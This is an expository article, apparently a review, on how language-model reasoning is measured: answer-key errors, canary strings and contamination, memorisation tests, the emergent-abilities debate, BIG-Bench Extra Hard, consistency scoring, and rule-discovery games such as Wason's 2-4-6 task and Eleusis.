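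The researchers checked 600 logic questions, 200 from each of three tasks. They removed only nine, all from the same task, and found no wrong answers in the key. In one reading-comprehension test, by comparison, they removed 86 of 250 questions. Puzzles about the order of objects have one right answer that anyone can check, whereas a question about a passage often has several acceptable answers that the key doesn't list.

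These counts are minimums, as Vendrow and colleagues point out, because the method misses any bad question on which every model agreed with the key. That could happen if the models had all seen the key in training, or if they all read an ambiguous question the same way.

Wrong answer keys affect high scores most. Suppose 10 of 200 keys are wrong. A solver who reasons perfectly scores 95%, and may score lower than a weaker solver who has memorised the mistakes. Someone guessing randomly among five options still scores about 20%, because a guess is as likely to match a wrong key as a right one. Wrong keys therefore can't explain PaLM's score on the Symbol Interpretation Task (SIT).

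Vendrow and colleagues also found that, for most of the tasks, every model they tested in January 2025 still made mistakes after the clean-up. Bad questions had accounted for more than half of the errors on most of the benchmarks they studied. The mistakes that remained are a reason to doubt the common practice of blaming the last errors on bad questions and moving on to a harder benchmark once models reach 90% or 95%. Since the BIG-bench logic questions needed so little cleaning, a model that gets 5% of them wrong is probably making real mistakes.

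### The canary string

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, is a different threat. A model that has memorised the answer to a logic puzzle can get it right without reasoning. BIG-bench's organisers expected this problem because their files were public and developers collect training text from across the internet. They put a canary string in every task. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) explains that a canary string is a unique sequence of characters for checking whether a model was trained on a document. Developers could search their training data for the string and delete any file that contained it. If a finished model could produce the string, its training data had evidently included some text containing it.

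Despite BIG-bench's canary string, portions of the benchmark were "inadvertently mixed into the training set" of GPT-4, according to a footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI therefore left BIG-bench out of its reported results. The footnote doesn't identify the portions. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) uses the case as an example of how even a concerted effort to protect a benchmark can fail.

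Other researchers tested GPT-4 on BIG-bench questions even though its developer thought its training data contained too much of BIG-bench for a fair test. They found that GPT-4 matched or beat people on 17 of the 23 BBH tasks. This is still evidence of progress, but it is weaker than it would be for a model that had not been trained on the questions.

Later models can produce the string too. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, an online forum post, lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, another post, reports that Gemini 3 Pro could reliably produce the string and concludes that Google probably trained it on a broad set of benchmark data.

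That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Blog posts about AI testing also contain the string, and makers of other benchmarks have built it into their own markers, so a model could learn it without seeing a single BIG-bench question. Dave Orr of Google replied that instead of filtering by canary string, the company searches its training data for the text of the test questions, which also catches copies posted without the string. This is reasonable, but it only works for benchmarks that Google thinks to look for, while filtering by the string would also catch obscure ones. A developer could use both. Anthropic's case is harder to explain because, as *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* points out, its public statements suggest that it does filter by canary string.

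OpenAI's footnote is much stronger evidence than any model's ability to recite the string, because OpenAI looked at its training data and found the questions there.

### Which way contamination pushes a score

Contamination usually raises scores. If a model has memorised the answers to a share m of the questions, and gets a share a of the others right, then

observed score = m + (1 − m) × a

A model that guesses on the formal fallacies task scores 50%. If it has memorised a fifth of the answers and guesses the rest, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%, and looks as though it can reason a little.

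Overlap between training and test data can have a large effect on scores. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 programming problems published before 2021 on the competition site Codeforces, but none of a set of more recent ones. OpenAI had initially reported no contamination on its Codeforces test. The same paper mentions a finding that Claude 3.5 "solved" some security puzzles by producing memorised answers. Those puzzles could not be solved as presented, so the answers are strong evidence of memorisation.

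Models can also benefit from practice at a task even if they haven't seen the exact questions. *Task Contamination*, by Li and Flanigan, compared the scores of GPT-3 models and several open models on datasets from before and after their training data was collected. The models did better on the older datasets, after allowing for difficulty. A few-shot prompt is supposed to introduce the model to a new task, which it can't do if the model has already seen hundreds of examples of that task in training.

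Correcting a score for chance also shows the most that memorisation could have contributed. GPT-4 Turbo scored 66% on formal fallacies, so it could have memorised at most 32% of the answers, since guessing would get about half of the rest right. Pawitan and Holmes acknowledge that they can't tell whether their models reasoned or had seen the questions before, but the models' scores on this task are too low for them to have memorised most of the answers.

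For the largest PaLM model on SIT, the limit on inflation from contamination is about 2%, because its score is near chance. If PaLM had memorised a few answers, its real ability would be even closer to zero. Contamination therefore doesn't explain the low scores of 2022, though it is a reason to doubt the high scores of later models.

Memorisation can lower a score when someone changes a familiar question so that its answer changes too. A model that remembers the original may give the old answer.

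### Changing the question

Evaluators can use this to check for memorisation and shortcuts. They make one change that shouldn't affect the answer and another that should reverse it. For the three BBH tasks, such changes might look like this:

| Task | Change that should make no difference | Change that should alter the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Formal fallacies | Rename Sondra and Pricilla | Conclude instead that no stepsister of Pricilla is a schoolmate of Sondra (now valid) |
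| Causal judgement | Make the wires green and white | Make the black wire the one that shouldn't touch the battery (now probably yes) |
| Logical deduction | Replace the birds with books | Put the owl to the right of the crow (now the owl) |

A solver that follows the argument gets all of these right. One that has memorised the originals tends to fail in the right-hand column, and one that matches words may fail in either column.

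The best-known test of this kind, by Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Kearns cites it among several studies in which seemingly meaningless changes shifted scores. The new names and numbers lowered scores by one to nine points, depending on the model. In a harder version, the researchers added a detail that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. Here is an invented example: "Maria picks 40 apples on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, but five of Tuesday's apples are rather small. How many apples does she have?" The answer is 70, but a solver who assumes every number matters would say 65. These additions lowered scores by up to 65 points, and even o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, lost 17 points.

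There are good reasons not to treat these drops as proof that the models weren't reasoning. The smallest could be due to chance, since a score of 90% on 100 questions has a standard error of three points. New numbers can also make the sums harder, so a lower score may reflect weak arithmetic instead of memorisation. *Measuring what Matters* points out that AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so scores on it don't predict how models will do with larger numbers.

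The extra details might also mislead people. Nearly every detail in a school problem matters, so a pupil might reasonably assume that the small apples don't count. Without a human baseline on the altered questions, we can't tell how many people would make the same mistake. This ambiguity might fully explain a 17-point drop, but not a 65-point drop.

The accuracy that remains matters as well as the size of the drop. A model that falls from 90% to 85% when the numbers in the problems are changed still solves most of the changed problems, which it can't have memorised. This suggests that the model has real but imperfect skill at school mathematics, and that familiarity with the original problems helps it a little.

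Irrelevant context seems to affect newer models less. In the tests by Romanou and colleagues, it lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 by five points or less on average. The benchmarks and the added text were different, so this doesn't measure progress on the same test.

Vendrow and colleagues found some failures that look like shortcuts even without altering the questions. One question says that stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and asks what "it" refers to. The answer is the coffee. Most of the models tested, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, got this wrong, perhaps because pens are usually full of ink. Changing "ink" to "coffee" makes the pen the right answer. On another type of question, which asks for the second of two events in time, several models gave the first event more than 85% of the time. That is far worse than guessing,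 so the models must have been following some consistent but wrong rule, which an average over a whole benchmark would hide.

Evaluators can test whether a model's answer depends on the premises by altering the question. That dependence is a large part of what "reasoning" should mean on a logic task. The same method works for scientific reasoning, where evaluators change the data and check whether the model's conclusion changes too.

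### What the reviews recommend

*Measuring what Matters* is the largest review of these problems, covering 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% included any evidence of construct validity. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately well.

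Its first recommendation is to define the ability precisely and to state what doesn't count, for example that repeating a memorised answer isn't reasoning. For formal fallacies, the ability could be defined as "judging whether a conclusion must be true if the premises are". A precise definition matters even more for causal judgement, because predicting what people will call a cause is a different ability from discovering a cause.

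The review also recommends measuring that ability and nothing else. If a task needs background knowledge or a strict answer format, its makers should test those separately. For the soap question, they could first ask the model whether "A is necessary for B" means that everyone with B has A. A model that gets this wrong has trouble with the wording, so its answer to the full question is weak evidence about its logic. When makers reuse old questions, as BBH did, they should report the weaknesses of the original set and explain what they changed.

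A single task can't fully separate an ability from its own quirks, so Kearns analyses many tasks together. The starting point is factor analysis, a method that psychologists use on human test scores. In its simplest form:

score on a task = weight × ability + error specific to the task

A task's weight on an ability measures how much that ability matters for the task, and the error term accounts for quirks such as awkward wording. If the formal fallacies and logical deduction tasks both had large weights on the same ability, and film recommendation had a small one, we would have some reason to call that ability reasoning.

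Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 BBH tasks. The standard method found one dominant factor, which seemed to be mostly a stand-in for model size. Scores on two BBH tasks can rise together simply because larger models do better at nearly everything, just as shoe size and reading scores rise together in a school because older children have bigger feet and read better. Kearns therefore built a statistical model in which ability depends partly on the logarithm of the number of parameters. The dominant factor disappeared, and the new ability estimates predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis better than those of a rival method. Researchers still have to use judgment to name the remaining factors.

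For subjective tasks, Ying and colleagues recommend collecting answers from many people and comparing the model's answers with the full distribution instead of a single answer key. If 60% of people find a remark ironic, a model that says so 60% of the time is more like people than one that always says yes. This makes sense for irony and causal judgement, but it would be a mistake for formal fallacies, where the aim is to be right. Ying and colleagues exclude tasks with an objective standard for the same reason.

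*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a benchmark's popularity doesn't make it valid. BBH's popularity, for example, is not evidence that its tasks measure reasoning.

To address contamination, *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* asks developers to report how much test data also appears in their training data, which outsiders can rarely search. A more ambitious solution is to keep the questions secret. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and three other organisations, in which a Gemini Flash Lite model takes confidential tests inside an encrypted environment. Google can't see the questions, so it can't train on them, even by accident. However, Vendrow and colleagues could find bad questions in old benchmarks only because the questions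 were public, so a secret test needs someone trustworthy to check its answer key.

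## Did the low scores of 2022 predict what later models would do?

In 2022, models scored no better than chance on about 45 BIG-bench tasks, and none had beaten the average human rater on any of the 23 tasks that became BBH. By early 2025, the best models scored above 90% on BBH, so the 2022 scores were a poor guide to the limits of language models. But the scores followed patterns, and researchers have since argued about what those patterns mean.

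### Steady gains and sudden jumps

BIG-bench's organisers used two measures to describe how scores on each task changed with model size. "Linearity" is high when scores rise steadily as models grow, and "breakthroughness" is high when scores stay low and then jump. Ye and colleagues give examples of tasks that rate high on each measure: recalling facts from Wikidata, a public database, for linearity, and arithmetic with altered rules for breakthroughness. Both examples fit the pattern Norelli reports, in which scores rise gradually on knowledge tasks and suddenly on tasks with several steps or brittle scoring.

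Quiz scores rise gradually because a quiz covers many separate facts, and a larger model gets a few more of them right. But in a task with several steps, a single mistake can make the final answer wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets every step of a five-step task right with probability p⁵. The last column below is for a multiple-choice version with five options, in which the model picks an option at random whenever it gets a step wrong.

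| Accuracy on each step | All five steps right | Score with five options |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 23% |
| 80% | 33% | 46% |
| 95% | 77% | 82% |

If a question takes five steps, raising accuracy on each step from 20% to 50% adds only three points to the share of questions with all five steps right. Raising it from 80% to 95% adds nearly 45. A model could therefore improve steadily at every step while its final score barely changes for a long time and then rises sharply. On multiple choice, a model with 50% accuracy per step would be hard to distinguish from one that guesses, because its score of 22.5% would be only about two standard errors above chance, even on a task with 990 questions like SIT.

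Brittle scoring can have the same effect. Suppose the reference answer is "3 May" and a model writes "May 3rd". Under exact match it scores zero, the same as a model that gets the date wrong. If a slightly larger model picks up the expected format from the worked examples, its score jumps.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. One of their examples is a BIG-bench arithmetic task that includes adding three-digit numbers. GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA, a Google model, until it reached 68 billion. Since these thresholds are so far apart, the size at which scores jump must depend on more than the task.

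"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" considered whether the scoring might be responsible for sudden jumps in performance. For six BIG-bench tasks with such jumps, it measured the models' cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model gives the correct answer a higher probability. The loss improved even among small models whose scores were near chance, so those models were making progress that the scores didn't show. But the paper judged scoring to be at best part of the explanation, because jumps also happen on multiple-choice tasks, where the model doesn't have to write out a long answer perfectly.

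In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, who also led the study of invalid worked examples, argued with another group of colleagues that emergent abilities result from the choice of metric, not from any fundamental change in larger models. Exact match on a long answer turns steady progress into a jump, as in the table above. Accuracy on multiple choice is also a coarse measure, because each answer scores either 1 or 0. Schaeffer's group proposed smoother metrics such as the Brier score, which uses the probability that the model gives to every option:

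Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ŷᵢⱼ)²

Here N is the number of questions, ŷᵢⱼ is the model's probability for option j of question i, and yᵢⱼ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower is better, and a perfect score is 0.

Du, Zeng and colleagues tested the argument in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mix of English and Chinese text, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and tested them on 12 datasets. They compared the models by pre-training loss rather than size. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in its training text.

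On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were GSM8K, a Chinese translation of it, and two large collections of exam questions, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. On these, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to giving the correct next token a typical probability of about 11%.

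Du and colleagues also tried smoother metrics on the two exam collections. The probability of the right option showed the same threshold as accuracy. The Brier score improved before the threshold, which seems to support Schaeffer's group, but a Brier score can improve without the model getting any better at telling right options from wrong ones. For example, two hypothetical models know nothing about a set of four-option questions. One gives 70% to an arbitrary option and 10% to each of the others, while the second gives every option 25%. The second model would get a better Brier score on average, even though it knows no more than the first.

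| | Arbitrary favourite | Even spread |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25% | 25% |
| Average probability of the right option | 25% | 25% |
| Brier score | 1.02 | 0.75 |

The second model gets a much better Brier score because it no longer assigns high probabilities without good reason. That is an improvement, but it won't help anyone who needs the answer. A similar change could partly explain the falling cross-entropy loss on Wei and colleagues' six tasks. A model that has learned only that the answer must be A, B, C or D raises the probability of the right letter from almost nothing to about 25%, without picking the right letter more often than chance.

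The metric probably explains many of the jumps on tasks scored by exact match, since steady progress on each step is enough to produce them. It doesn't explain the exam results, where even the probability of the right option stayed flat. Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions doesn't seem a good explanation either, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, rose from the start. Du and colleagues suggest that the exams are simply harder. Their evidence is also limited, because they tried the smoother metrics on only two datasets, neither from BIG-bench, and the figure of 2.2 would change with different training text or a different way of splitting it into tokens.

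Models with the same loss got about the same scores whatever their size, which may be the more useful result for anyone reading the 2022 scores. A small model trained on more text can match a larger one trained on less. For example, LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less than a tenth of the parameters. BIG-bench's curves mostly plotted scores against size, so they left out much of what determined the scores.

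### How predictable were the scores?

If emergent abilities were completely unpredictable, it would be impossible to guess a model's score on a task from the results of other models. Ye and colleagues tried exactly that with their BIG-bench records. Their best predictor was a small neural network. Its inputs were the model family, the number of parameters, the task and the number of solved examples in the prompt, and its output was a score between 0 and 1. They measured its success with

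R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a predictor that always gives the average score.

When they hid a random selection of records, R² was above 0.95 and the typical error was under five points out of 100. This was a fairly easy test, because the network's training data often included the same model on the same task with a different number of examples. In the hardest version, they hid every record that combined certain model families with certain tasks, and R² fell to 0.86.

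Tasks that Wei and colleagues had classed as emergent were only slightly harder to predict, with an R² of 0.94 compared with 0.95 for the rest. The altered arithmetic task was among the most predictable, despite its sudden jump in scores. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the network's training data, which showed where the jump occurred in other models or with other numbers of examples in the prompt. They think a jump would still be hard to predict from a description of the task alone.

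The curves had largely the same shapes across the model families of the time. For example, the network predicted Gopher's scores much better when it also learned from other families (R² of 0.87) than when it learned only from Gopher's own records (0.74).

This result supports forecasting less strongly than its R² of 0.95 suggests. Much of the variation in BIG-bench scores is between easy and hard tasks, so a predictor can raise its R² just by learning which tasks are hard. On SIT, always predicting 20% would be almost exactly right for every model in the records, but it wouldn't help anyone work out when a model would first solve the task. The researchers also dropped tasks on which every model scored zero, which removed some of the cases a forecaster would most want to know about. Predictions were also worse for larger models, which matter most for predicting how later models will do.

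The predictor also could not represent a new kind of training. It could fill in missing results for models from 2020 to 2022, but it had no basis for predicting how models trained to reason at length would score.

### What a flat curve could show in 2022

A flat curve was good evidence that the models tested couldn't do the task at those sizes and with those prompts. It was also a reason not to expect much from a slightly larger model of the same kind. In 2022, a company that needed a program to solve SIT questions would have been right not to choose PaLM.

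The low scores of 2022 didn't show that larger models would fail. Wei and colleagues discuss an earlier case, Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one solved example, GPT-3 models across a huge range of sizes did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers plausibly suggested that the cause might be its training objective or its architecture, which reads text in only one direction, and proposed training a model that reads in both. But PaLM, which has the same basic design as GPT-3, did better than guessing once it reached 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training compute, so reading in both directions wasn't necessary to beat chance.

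A curve can also be flat because of how the questions were chosen. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, selected questions that GPT-3 models tended to get wrong. No GPT-3 model beat chance on it, but the largest Gopher model scored more than 20 points above chance. BIG-bench's organisers preferred tasks that existing models couldn't do, though they didn't select individual questions this way.

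Flat curves were also weak evidence that larger models would do better. Wei and colleagues call the dozens of BIG-bench tasks on which the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models still scored at chance "prime candidates for future emergence". That was a reasonable guess, but a flat curve doesn't show whether scores will jump at twice the size, at a hundred times the size, or never. Wei and colleagues saw the loss improve before the scores did, but still couldn't predict where the jump would be.

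Later progress also came from changes other than adding parameters, so extending the 2022 curves to larger models would have missed it. Having models write out their reasoning before answering raised BBH scores without any change to the models themselves. Companies then trained models to reason at length. On the 2024 AIME, the American mathematics competition, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o scored 13.4%, according to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 83.3%, and o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, scored 87.3% at high effort.

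### Why BBH needed a replacement

Once models scored above 90% on BBH, it could no longer separate the good from the very good, and developers stopped including it in their reports on new models. In 2025, researchers mostly from Google published BIG-Bench Extra Hard, or BBEH, which replaces each of the 23 BBH tasks with a harder one. They list several weaknesses of the old set:

- Guessing works too well. Eight tasks have only two possible answers, and another five have at most five.
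- Some tasks have shortcuts. In one, the solver has to name the shape that a series of drawing commands produces, and whenever there are three line commands, the answer is "triangle".
- The questions are short, with an average of about 700 characters.
- Most questions need only a few steps of reasoning.
- The tasks leave out many skills, such as learning a new rule from examples or finding the mistake in someone else's reasoning.

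The first two weaknesses mean that a score of 90% exaggerates what a model can do. Because of the others, even an accurate score of 90% would cover only a fairly limited kind of reasoning.

To make the new tasks hard, the researchers tested every draft on two reference models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and an experimental Gemini model that reasons at length. If either scored 70% or more, they made the task harder or replaced it, and tested again. For the Boolean expressions task, they first made the expressions much longer, but one of the models still did well. They found from its answers that it was writing a line of Python to evaluate the whole expression, so they replaced some of the "True" and "False" values with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which Python can't evaluate.

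On average, the finished questions are about six times as long as BBH's, and the same model's answers to them are about seven times as long as its answers to BBH's. Each task has 200 questions, except for one with 120.

This method guarantees low scores at first, at least for the reference models, and shapes the test around their weaknesses. The researchers point out that if the reference model had not used Python, they might have settled for long Boolean expressions that any model with access to code could solve. They also warn that comparisons between the reference models and others may be unfair. So the low scores on BBEH, like those on BIG-bench in 2022, partly reflect how its makers built it.

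Some replacements also test a different ability. BBEH replaces BBH's formal fallacies task, for example, with zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out who has what. Both involve logic, but someone can be good at one and poor at the other. A much lower score on BBEH therefore doesn't show that a model's 90% on BBH was wrong.

### The first BBEH scores

BBEH's main score is a harmonic mean, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the scores. A model that scores 90% on one task and 10% on another has a plain average of 50%, but a harmonic mean of

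2 / (1/90 + 1/10) = 18%

A model that scores 50% on both tasks has an arithmetic mean and a harmonic mean of 50%. When the scores are uneven, the harmonic mean is lower than the arithmetic mean, so it penalises models with weak spots. This makes sense if the aim is to measure general reasoning. A single score of zero would reduce the harmonic mean to zero, so the researchers add 1 to every score before calculating it.

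| Solver | Harmonic mean | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 2.4% | 8.4% |
| Best general-purpose model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 9.8% | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model | 6.8% | about 35% |
| Best reasoning model (o3-mini, high effort) | 44.8% | 54.2% |

DeepSeek R1 scores much higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash on the plain average but lower on the harmonic mean, mainly because R1 scored zero on two of the 23 tasks. If it had scored 10% on both, its harmonic mean would have more than doubled, to about 15%, while its plain average would have risen by less than one point. Because two tasks can change the harmonic mean this much, it is a poor way to rank models, though it is useful for detecting that something has gone wrong.

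Low scores may reflect unfinished answers rather than poor reasoning. Several models scored below chance on some tasks. R1, for example, scored 8% on the zebra puzzles, where guessing would get about 15%. The researchers found that in most of the below-chance cases, the model had run out of space for its output before finishing and its text had degenerated, so there was no final answer to mark.

The scores on individual tasks are more informative than either average. These are some of them, in per cent:

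| BBEH task | Chance | GPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects in a very long list | 0 | 6.5 | 76.5 | 90.0 |
| Finding meeting times in several calendars | 0 | 0 | 0 | 68.5 |
| Deduction from conflicting rules | 33.3 | 41.0 | 75.5 | 53.0 |
| Causal understanding | 38.0 | 54.0 | 54.5 | 54.0 |
| Working out a new adjective order from examples | 0 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 32.0 |
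| Working out an unfamiliar language from examples | 0 | 15.5 | 19.5 | 17.0 |
| Picking the funniest cartoon caption | 10.0 | 23.0 | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| Detecting sarcasm in three posts | 12.5 | 38.5 | 28.5 | 24.0 |

Both reasoning models did far better than GPT-4o on counting and arithmetic, and o3-mini also did far better on planning. Carefully following a procedure is enough to solve any of these tasks. The reasoning models did no better than GPT-4o on questions about causes, and they did worse on humour and sarcasm. The researchers conclude that training models to reason had so far helped mainly with formal problems. But the highest achievable score may also be lower on the less formal tasks, since their answer keys are more open to dispute.

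The two tasks where the solver works out a rule from examples come closest to scientific reasoning, because they require forming a hypothesis about adjective order or grammar and then applying it. The best scores on them were 32% and 19.5%, well below the same models' scores on counting. Even these tasks cover only part of scientific inquiry, since the solver can't ask for another example when unsure.

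These scores are all from early 2025, and the models are now old. The scores show how hard BBEH was when it appeared, but they are weak evidence of what models can do in late 2026. Models went from failing BBH's tasks to solving them in under three years, so it would be a mistake to treat 44.8% as a limit.

### Right once, or right every time

Nearly all the scores discussed so far are averages, and an average hides whether a model is reliable. Suppose that model X always answers the same 80 of 100 questions correctly and always fails the other 20, while model Y has an 80% chance of getting any question right. After four attempts at every question, their results would be roughly:

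| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on a single try | 80% | 80% |
| Questions right at least once in four tries | 80% | 99.8% |
| Questions right in all four tries | 80% | 41% |

Model Y can solve almost every question, but none reliably. Model X is reliable on most questions but has a definite gap in what it can solve. The second row is the one to use for deciding whether a model lacks an ability, and the third for deciding whether to depend on it.

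In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) applied this distinction to questions that people find easy. Their benchmark has 544 questions in groups of four, and each group contains an original question and close variants of it. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. A model scores on consistency only if it answers a group's variants correctly across repeated attempts.

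The five best of 18 models got between 96% and 98% of the questions right on a single try. When the researchers gave credit for succeeding at least once in several attempts, all five reached 100%. When they required consistency, the five scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Weaker models did much worse, and one of the 18 had an 80-point gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently.

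These questions also came from a search for failures. Each original question qualified only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts per model, or 20 attempts in all. Even if all five models had a 97% chance of getting a question right each time, and their mistakes were independent, the question would have a 46% chance of qualifying. Such a weak filter helps explain why nearly every model could solve nearly everything at least once. The benchmark had many questions that models sometimes get wrong, but few that they can't do at all. It measures how often models make silly mistakes on questions of this type, but not how often they make them on easy questions in general.

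Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. The most common kinds of mistake were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%), according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. SIT also requires counting shapes and comparing their positions, but it presents them as text, so we can't infer from these mistakes how current models would do on it.

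Small error rates matter more as tasks get longer, which is also why five-step problems lowered scores in 2022. A model that is right 97% of the time on each step has about an even chance of getting through 23 steps without a mistake. A scientific investigation can easily have that many steps, although an investigator who checks results along the way can catch some errors.

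## Can models find a hidden rule by experiment?

Unlike fixed questions, games with a hidden rule, such as Zendo, give players the results they need to catch errors along the way. Players also choose each experiment and decide when the evidence is strong enough to stop, neither of which SIT allowed. The tester knows the rule, so marking the answer is much easier than judging real research. New rules are also easy to write, which makes contamination less of a problem.

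### The 2-4-6 problem

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. An experimenter said yes or no to each one. People tend to guess a rule like "even numbers going up by two" and test it with 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both get a yes, because the actual rule is any three numbers in increasing order.

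*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only six people were right the first time they announced a rule, though 21 were right eventually. Those six had proposed, on average, 1.79 triples that broke their current hypothesis for every triple that fitted it. Among the people whose first announcement was wrong, the ratio was 0.24. Psychologists call the tendency to look for supporting evidence confirmation bias.

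Testing examples that fit your hypothesis isn't always a mistake, however. Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987 that the right test depends on how the hypothesis relates to the rule:

| The hypothesis is… | Hypothesis | Actual rule | A test that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | Even numbers going up by two | Any increasing numbers | 1, 5, 30 breaks the hypothesis but gets a yes |
| Too broad | Any increasing numbers | Even numbers going up by two | 1, 5, 30 fits the hypothesis but gets a no |
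| Partly right | Three even numbers | Any increasing numbers | 6, 4, 2 fits but gets a no; 1, 5, 30 breaks it but gets a yes |

In Wason's problem, testing examples that fit the hypothesis doesn't reveal the error, because 2, 4, 6 suggests a hypothesis that is too narrow. If a hypothesis is too broad, only examples that fit it can refute it.

### Early tests on language models

In 2023 a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, gave GPT-4 a puzzle that psychologists had devised for children. A machine lights up if at least one of the objects on it is a "Blicket", and the player has to work out which objects are Blickets. GPT-4 had nine objects to classify, and after four demonstrations it could run up to ten tests of its own.

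GPT-4 did better when it wrote down its observations and the software showed them to it again. When it had to answer from the demonstrations alone, it never classified all nine objects correctly. It succeeded in one of 25 trials when it could run tests and take informal notes, and in three when it took notes in a structured format of its own choosing. When the team gave it the best format from the earlier runs, it succeeded in 11. The difference between one and three could easily be luck, but 11 is a clear improvement. Even so, ten tests are enough to solve the puzzle every time, by putting each of the nine objects on the machine by itself.

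*Numberwang* (eggsyntax and ncase, 2025) tested 11 models on a harder version of Wason's task, with ten rules about lists of whole numbers. The easiest was Wason's rule, and one of the hardest was that each number is the first non-zero digit of the previous number divided by 17. For each rule, a model saw three lists that fitted it. The model could then propose five lists per round for up to 19 rounds before giving one final answer.

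On average the models found 11% of the rules. Four models found none and five found one. OpenAI's o1-preview found three, and Anthropic's Claude 3.6 Sonnet found four. Sonnet's lead is uncertain because it found only three on two reruns and the researchers had developed the prompt mostly with that model.

Models, mainly smaller ones, failed to produce output in the required format in about a quarter of cases. Those failures show little about reasoning, but leaving them out would raise the average only to about 15%. The main problem in the other cases was that models didn't consistently try to refute their hypotheses, although the prompt repeatedly told them to. Some responded to contrary evidence by adding special cases to a hypothesis instead of dropping it. Smaller models also made arithmetic mistakes when they analysed the lists.

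In one task, o1-preview failed because it stopped testing too early. The rule was that the number of items in the list must be prime. After four rounds, lists of two and three numbers had passed and single numbers had failed, and o1-preview concluded that any list of at least two numbers would pass. It still had 15 rounds left, and a list of four numbers would have refuted that conclusion. Because the hypothesis was too broad, only a list that fitted it could have shown the error.

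*Numberwang* was a pilot, with few rules and one attempt at each. Claude 3.6 Sonnet judged the lists and the final answers, including its own. The human comparison is also weak. *Numberwang* notes that only about 20% of Wason's participants succeeded, which matches the six who were right first time. But those people saw a deliberately misleading example and faced only the easiest rule. The *Numberwang* authors also played four informal rounds with each other, using different rules, and found every rule in two to 11 turns.

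They planned a larger study for early 2025, set in randomly generated worlds with invented words. A model might discover, for instance, that "splorficating" a "zorple" doubles its "zibblosity". Such rules could not be in the training data. No results from that study appear to have been published, but other researchers have since built similar tests.

### Eleusis and the decision to guess

In February 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, published a benchmark by David Louapre based on Eleusis, a card game from the 1950s. A secret rule determines which cards a player may add to a line of cards. The benchmark has 26 rules, such as "only red cards" and "alternate between odd and even ranks". Each turn goes as follows:

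1. The model sees the cards accepted and rejected so far, its hand of 12 cards, its reasoning from the last three turns and any wrong guesses.
2. It chooses a card to play, states its best current hypothesis and rates its confidence from 0 to 10.
3. It decides whether to make that hypothesis an official guess.
4. The program accepts or rejects the card.

A round lasts up to 30 turns. A model loses one point for each turn of delay and two for each wrong guess, so to score well it must find the rule quickly and know when to trust it. Each model played 78 rounds, three for each rule, with the cards shuffled differently each time.

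The benchmark compares rules by simulation, so the wording of a guess doesn't matter. A second language model turns the guess into code, and a program plays out 100 random continuations of the game, checking all 52 cards at every step. The guess counts as correct if it always agrees with the secret rule. For example, if the secret rule is "same colour as the previous card" and the first card is red, only red cards can follow, so "only red cards" also counts as correct.

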